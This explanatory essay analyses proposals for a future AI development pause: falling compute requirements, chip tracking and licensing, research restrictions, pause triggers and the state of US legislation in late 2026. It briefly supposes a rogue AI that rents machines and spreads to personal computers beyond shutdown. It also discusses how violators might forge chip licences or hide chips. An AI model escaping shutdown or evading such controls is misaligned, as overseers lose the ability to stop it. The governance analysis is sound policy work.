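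A violator also needs chips, not just a small site. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, and a purchase of that size normally leaves records. But the chips may already be in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after investigators had traced as many as they could.

The dates also depend on several other assumptions. A violator willing to let the run take twice as long would need half as many chips. The requirement would then have to fall only fivefold, which takes about 18 months at the low rate and five months at the high one. Newer chips that do twice as much computing per watt would also halve the size of the site.

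The example also assumes that a training run on 100,000 chips is enough to produce a dangerous model. William Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was more than 100,000 chips, so the example roughly describes copying today's best models. If a dangerous model would take a million chips today, the requirement would have to fall a hundredfold before 10,000 were enough. That would take 4.2 years at the low rate and about 13 months at the high one.

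### The dispute over the rate

The low figure of 3-fold comes from a 2024 analysis that covered only pre-training, between 2012 and 2023. The high one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from MIRI about models released since 2023. The post tracks the least compute that anyone had used to reach each level of benchmark performance. That minimum fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average across the levels, but the median was 16-fold. The rate was about 30,000-fold at one level and only 2-fold at another, so a few unusual models may be distorting the average. The post's own guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

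Ho, Denain and colleagues used a similar method to check their main results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and they considered the method "quite unreliable". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho kept 10-fold as a best guess, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold, but suggested that this answer could easily change.

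Much of the improvement may come from better training data, including data distilled from stronger models, rather than from better algorithms. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives a reason to expect slower progress in small projects. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. For models trained with little compute, the researchers could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest came from methods that help mainly in large training runs. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* similarly finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

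These results are less reassuring for a pause than they sound. Epoch AI points out that the experiments behind the first result used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI draft's limit. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would be small for a leading company but would have far more compute than those experiments used, so it would get much of the benefit of scale.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Chips needed after two years |
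|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 years | 39,000 |
| 3-fold | Barnett's low figure | 2.1 years | 11,000 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 1,000 |
| 20-fold | MIRI author's own guess | 9 months | 250 |
| 60-fold | Barnett's high figure | 7 months | 28 |

The rate in the last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend, because after one more year of it, a single chip could do what takes 100,000 today. The middle rows seem more reasonable but are still concerning, because at those rates today's best models would be within reach of a 10,000-chip site by about the end of 2027.

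The faster estimates also measure how quickly other developers catch up with a level that a leading model has already reached. These developers know the level is achievable and can often train on the leading model's outputs. The estimates therefore apply to a violator who wants to copy an existing model, but one trying to go beyond every existing model would have nothing to copy and would probably progress more slowly.

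All these rates come from years when companies had a growing supply of chips and researchers were free to publish. A pause would change both conditions, but only once it began. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, governments that wait two years would start their pause when 1,000 chips can do what takes 100,000 today.

### Limits on research

Barnett thinks a pause lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on AI research, as the MIRI draft proposes. These restrictions might work quite well. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

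If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold fall in the compute requirement would take about 21 years at the low rate and 5.6 years at the high one. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the people who carried on would try the most promising ideas first. But even a much smaller slowdown would give the inspectors years instead of months.

The problem is checking that everyone has stopped. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 without registering them. Lowering that limit would not help much, because Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight chips in the world.

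Chip controls would still slow some research. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to find out which are worth using. If the most valuable advances also need the most compute, a pause could block them while minor improvements continued.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help with the rest. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret laboratory would have trouble hiding their disappearance.

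Inspectors could also review the code for training runs at monitored sites and look for unfamiliar methods. This would make it harder for a secret laboratory to use its discoveries on the world's largest clusters, though it would not find the laboratory. The laboratory could still use them in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would need chips but hardly any people, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

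Measures such as search warrants, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers also pose a serious risk to civil liberties, because governments could easily use them to suppress legitimate science or political opponents. A government might therefore have good reasons to reject the restrictions even if they worked.

### Why nobody can locate the point of no return

Barnett does not give a date after which restraint becomes impossible, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Developers also cannot predict a model's abilities before training it, and there is no reliable test for whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself.

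The effect of this ignorance is easy to see in the case of hidden training. Let *R* be the number of chips that a dangerous model would need today, and *H* the largest number that a violator could gather unnoticed. The time left until *H* chips are enough is

*T = log(R / H) / log(g)*

With *R* at a million, *H* at 10,000 and a 3-fold yearly fall, governments have 4.2 years. With *H* still at 10,000 but *R* at 100,000 and a 60-fold yearly fall, they have seven months. They have no time if *R* is still 100,000 and a violator could already hide that many chips, which is at the edge of what Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. The available evidence does not rule out any of these cases.

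Progress towards automated research is no easier to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates for the speed-up at Anthropic showed. The website Globaia notes that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during that assessment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions. A foreign government would be even less likely than METR to recognise the decisive moment.

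Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. He proposes that they preserve the option of a pause without declaring one now. This weakens the objection that, since the signal will never be clear, his reasoning would justify acting at any time.

### Is it already too late?

Someone could accept most of this and conclude that it is already too late for governments to enforce a pause. Many chips have no known owner. Researchers have published many of the methods that make training cheaper, and anyone can keep a copy of the open models. METR found that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it substantially helps to build a dangerous one. He assumes that today's models are safe enough to keep running, but he published the paper in August, three months before METR's findings.

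That conclusion goes too far. Helping researchers work faster is different from replacing them, and METR found that models were still poor at some of the judgements that research requires. More importantly, training a leading model still takes a very large site. At the same power per chip as before, the 100,000 chips in Fithian's estimate for Astra would use about 100 megawatts, ten times the satellite limit. Barnett himself says relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. The very largest are well known. Epoch AI says, in posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that none will be meaningfully bigger than the current record holder, Colossus 2, until the second half of 2027.

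The largest training runs have kept growing even as training has become more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that their compute has grown about fivefold a year. Companies have used better methods to build better models, and have also bought more chips. A pause that began soon could therefore still prevent almost anyone from training a model much better than today's, at least for a year or two.

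A later pause could do the same for the leading models of its time, because those will presumably need huge sites too. But it would freeze AI at a more capable level. If models at that level turned out to be dangerous already, stopping large training runs would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to find every small cluster that could run a stolen or leaked copy.

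## Is it worth building the machinery now to switch on later?

The cheaper parts are probably worth building now. Governments could set up the registry, chip tracking, monitoring tools, inspectorate and legal powers, and decide later whether to declare a pause. This "halt infrastructure" would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent. It is harder to say how else a government might use it, and who should decide when to switch it on.

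### Four proposals

To keep a future pause possible, Barnett makes five recommendations, which he expects to cost relatively little today:

1. Track existing chips, and require the next generation to prove where they are before they will run. Small buyers would mostly rent chips through the cloud instead of owning them.
2. Keep the chip supply chain concentrated by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment.
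3. Develop tools for monitoring chips that can withstand attacks by a state.
4. Track what AI can do, through mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware. Resident inspectors, like those of the US nuclear regulator, are a further option.
5. Start exchanging information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

He discusses funding mainly for the third item. Governments could use their own laboratories, pay academics and companies, or require chipmakers to do the work, in which case the chipmakers' customers would probably pay much of the cost.

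Barnett and colleagues start from what a government might need to restrict, whether training, post-training or inference. The paper lists 35 measures that could help enforce such restrictions, and rates 15 as technologically ready, 12 as needing significant effort and 8 as lacking a working prototype. It also compares plans for a halt, most of which depend on at least one measure without a working prototype. The paper's list of priorities doesn't include a budget.

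The closest thing to a literal switch comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of the authors belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. Their "pause button" combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls on production and exports. The part most like a button is offline licensing:

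1. A regulator gives each chip a licence to perform a fixed number of operations.
2. Software inside the chip counts them.
3. When the chip reaches its limit, it stops or slows down until the regulator issues a new licence.
4. To start a pause, the regulator stops issuing licences.

Chip licensing would work without an internet connection, because the owner could load the licence from a disk. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version for existing chips could be ready within a year, but a well-equipped owner might tamper with it or forge licences. Stronger versions need new hardware and several years of research. A company could also split a banned training run among many chips so that each stays within its limit.

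The paper barely discusses money, beyond suggesting international help for countries with weak regulators. But it does offer a useful precedent, Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The US government paid companies billions of dollars in advance, and they began making vaccines before regulators had approved them. Some of that money would have been wasted if the trials had failed, but waiting for the results would have delayed the vaccines by months.

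The fourth proposal has by far the most powerful supporters and the least detail. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count in which the signatories make up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are approximate because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate, so that people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act.

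| Proposal | What to build first | Who would pay | What would start the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Chip tracking, monitoring tools, reports on capabilities | Governments or chipmakers, for the monitoring tools | A decision made before AI can automate AI research |
| Barnett and colleagues | Means to restrict training, post-training and inference | Not stated | Thresholds, or leaders' reaction to a disaster |
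| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip licences, a global registry, production quotas | Mostly not stated | A compute threshold that experts revise |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Unspecified technical and governance tools | The US would "support" the effort | Not stated |

### Putting numbers on the option

Halt infrastructure resembles a financial option, in which the buyer pays a small sum now for the right to do something later. A simple estimate of its value is

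*V = p × Δq × H − C*

Here *p* is the chance that governments will want a pause, and *Δq* is how much preparing early raises the chance that the pause works. *H* is the harm a working pause would avoid, minus the benefits of AI that people would lose, and *C* is the cost of preparing.

As a purely illustrative example, suppose *p* is 10%, *Δq* is 10 percentage points and *H* is $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output. Suppose also that preparation costs $2 billion a year, roughly four times the IAEA's regular annual budget, for five years. The expected benefit is then $100 billion and the total cost is $10 billion, so the option is worth $90 billion.

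The break-even chance that governments will want a pause is

*p\* = C / (Δq × H)*

which is 1% in this example. Someone could think a pause very unlikely and still want to prepare for one. But the answer changes if the other numbers are less favourable:

| Illustrative case | *p* | *Δq* | *H* | *C* | Value | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2% | 2 points | $2 trillion | $20 billion | −$19 billion | 50% |
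| Middle | 10% | 10 points | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $90 billion | 1% |
| Supporter | 30% | 30 points | $50 trillion | $10 billion | $4.5 trillion | 0.07% |

None of the sceptic's numbers is outlandish, but the formula multiplies three of them, so moderate pessimism about each makes the total benefit tiny. People who think AI could kill everyone might instead set *H* so high that almost any chance of success would justify almost any cost, and the formula would then be of little use to them.

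*Δq* may be the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on when leaders want the pause. If they want one in three months, very little would be ready. If they want one in ten years, a dangerous model may take so few chips to train that a registry no longer helps much. Preparation helps most if they want the pause sometime between those dates. A government that started now might have monitoring equipment by mid-2029. One that waited until mid-2029 would have none before the end of 2030, even on the fast 18-month schedule.

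Governments could also start with a registry and research on monitoring tools, then decide later whether to pay for thousands of devices. That would limit the loss if the research failed or AI turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

The formula leaves out the chance that the machinery itself causes harm. If *m* is the extra chance of serious abuse or a needless pause, and *M* is the damage that would do, the value becomes

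*V = p × Δq × H − C − m × M*

In the middle case, with *M* at $5 trillion, an extra risk of just 1.8% would cancel the whole benefit. Governments should therefore worry more about safeguards than about the budget.

### Surveillance and power

A registry linked to chip licences would give whoever controlled it power over every large AI company. A president could threaten to withhold licences from a company that criticised the government, or protect one run by a friend. This worry is realistic. In November, as Lau and colleagues report, Donald Trump and his vice-president pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board did so even though neither man had the power to switch off Nvidia's chips.

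Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling a dangerous model after someone has built it would require much more invasive measures. This argument is persuasive for rules on large data centres, because the alternative might be to police every small cluster able to run the model. It is less persuasive for surveillance of researchers, which would be invasive from the start. I would build the data-centre controls first and leave researchers alone unless a pause began.

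Some safeguards could be built into the design. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose publishing the design of the secure processors so that anyone can check them. They also suggest requiring several parties to jointly approve the release of a locked model. A licensing system could use the same rule, so that no single official could issue or refuse licences. But the more people who must agree, the longer it would take to switch on enforcement.

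Cloud companies might gain power too. Barnett's plan to make small buyers rent chips instead of buying them would simplify inspections, but it would also send more customers to companies that already dominate the market.

### A pause that never ends, or ends badly

Temporary powers often become permanent, and some people who want the option of a pause fear this too. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter promised to fight to ensure "we don't pause forever", according to Zvi.

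The usual remedy is an expiry date, so that a pause ends unless legislators vote to extend it. The end date must not depend on something that opponents of AI could delay indefinitely. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, has this weakness. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A Congress that wanted the pause to continue could refuse to fund the staff.

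Ending a pause abruptly could also be dangerous. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, companies would have four times as many after a two-year pause. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell by two-thirds each year, those chips could do the work of 36 times today's stock. Researchers would probably make slower progress during a pause, so the jump should be smaller than that.

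Halt infrastructure could help governments control the restart after a pause. Regulators with working monitors could raise the compute limit a little at a time and test the resulting models before raising it again. Production quotas could also stop unused chips from piling up. A government that could only cut the power would have much less control.

### What if nobody ever wants it?

The formula already accounts for the chance that leaders never want a pause, which is 90% in the middle case. The machinery would still have some use if they never did. Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A chip registry would help catch smugglers, and reports on capabilities would help governments prepare for cyberattacks. These benefits lower the break-even chance further.

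The machinery would need upkeep, though. Companies replace their chips, and inspectors forget procedures they never practise. If ten years passed without a pause, governments might be paying for tools that did not work on current hardware.

Public opinion suggests demand could appear. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But people who think AI is developing too fast may still object if a pause takes away their job or a service they use, so this poll is weak evidence for *p*.

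### Preparing instead of pausing

To people who think the danger is already too high, preparation can look like an excuse for delay. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, says the letter's authors were "softpedaling". He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once rather than start developing tools for closing bridges.

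I think he is right that preparation can become a substitute for action, especially when it has no deadline. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, shows how this can happen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits, wording that nobody can enforce.

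But the two aims need not compete. A country that paused its own companies tomorrow would still want a registry and monitors before it could trust a rival to stop, and the pause would give engineers more time to build them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop development first and build the institution during the pause. Preparing now makes sense because there may be enough votes for it, while there aren't enough for a pause.

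### How it looks from Beijing

If the United States built this machinery alone, China could reasonably see it as a weapon. American officials would know where many of the world's chips were and might be able to switch some of them off. They could also use a detailed list of data centres to choose targets. Chinese leaders might respond by stockpiling and hiding chips.

Barnett's recommendations partly conflict. He wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment away from countries that might not comply with a future agreement, but he also wants better diplomacy between the United States and China, and Beijing will see tighter export controls as unfriendly. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that such controls would strengthen America's bargaining position if it ever wanted a treaty. The controls might give the United States more to offer but also make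 China less willing to trust it.

The best reply is to build the tools jointly, with the same obligations on both sides. Researchers from the US and China have made a start. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues argue that verification could allow more cooperation by making each side more confident that the other is keeping its commitments. Joint research on network taps or power meters could come first, because it would reveal far less than a list of military data centres would.

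### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Building enforcement machinery early is only useful if somebody switches it on at the right time. The proposals contain three main kinds of trigger, and all of them have serious problems.

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals often put the first ceiling at 10^25 FLOP, and the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the same figure. A site with 100,000 H100s would pass it in a little over a day. A threshold that low would start a pause immediately, so it can't be used to detect a future danger. Both proposals would let officials or experts revise the number. Al Ramiah and colleagues would revise it when a new model matched earlier performance with less compute, but they leave open which tests to use.

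A capability threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research, is closer to what governments care about. No reliable test for that ability exists, and even a fairly good one would often raise false alarms. As an illustration, suppose 50 out of 1,000 new models have the dangerous ability. If the test flags 40 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 safe models, only about 30% of the flagged models are dangerous.

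Whether to pause after such an alarm depends on how much harm would come from pausing for a false alarm and from ignoring a real one. If the alarm has a 30% chance of being real, a pause is worth it if the harm it would prevent in a real case is more than about 2.4 times the harm it would cause in a false alarm. A 30% chance might justify stopping one company for a month while experts run better tests, but it would be a poor reason to stop the whole industry for years.

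Others expect a disaster to be the trigger. Barnett and colleagues describe a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, in which leaders first contain an emergency and then set up global monitoring of compute. This containment might involve finding the machines a rogue AI is using and stopping it from renting more. Barnett and colleagues are not sure anyone could shut the AI down if it had spread to ordinary personal computers.

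Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told Shapira that they expect an "AI Chernobyl", such as a blackout that kills many people. They think Trump would then deal directly with Xi, because a treaty would need Senate approval. They want enforcement tools ready before the two leaders meet.

A disaster is probably the most realistic way leaders would come to want a pause, but it would be a very unreliable warning. It might come too late or never come at all, since an AI could quietly speed up research without killing anyone first. Shocking events also don't guarantee action. Wiblin counts July's attack on Hugging Face among the events that did most to build support in Congress, yet neither Washington nor Beijing ordered a pause.

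Who decides matters as much as the evidence. Companies have the best information but a strong interest in continuing. A president can act fast, though the current one is reluctant. Legislators have more democratic authority but act more slowly. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wants democratic processes to settle the pace of AI, which he says is impossible if the public can't see what the companies are doing.

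A reasonable compromise would let an independent agency order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, when a model failed agreed tests, and require a vote for a longer one. Coordinating a pause between countries would be harder, because China would have to believe an alarm raised inside an American company. If it didn't, the United States might have to pause alone or ignore the warning. The information exchange Barnett proposes could help, but only if it included test results that both sides could check.

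### What governments have paid for so far

By December 2026 very little of this machinery had either a law or a large budget behind it.

| Part | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip tracking | American bills pending; Nvidia's own tracking covers some customers |
| Monitoring tools | Small grants, company pilots and a government-funded red team |
| Reports on capabilities | Some European powers in force; new American federal rules pending |
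| Legal power to stop training | American bills introduced, none passed |
| Agreement between rivals | A US–China dialogue, with no limits on training |

The chip measures in the defence bill have the best chance of becoming law soon, but none would create a power to pause AI. Crowell & Moring says in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that Congress may restrict chip exports before the new members take their seats in January.

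The FRONTIER Act would supply some of the evidence that a trigger needs. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has separately called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but that authority would apply only after training.

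Officials have already used export controls to restrict AI deployment on an ad hoc basis. They suspended Anthropic's models in June and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, Fortune reports. Trump has shown no wish to turn this into a permanent system. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

If the president vetoed the bill, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January, so even if they all agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks winning those votes will take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack, and he wants people to draft good legislation before it comes.

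He thinks funding has a better chance. Congress could properly fund CAISSI, the federal body most likely to regulate AI, through a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto. That would pay for some of the experts a pause would need, without requiring anyone to vote for a pause.
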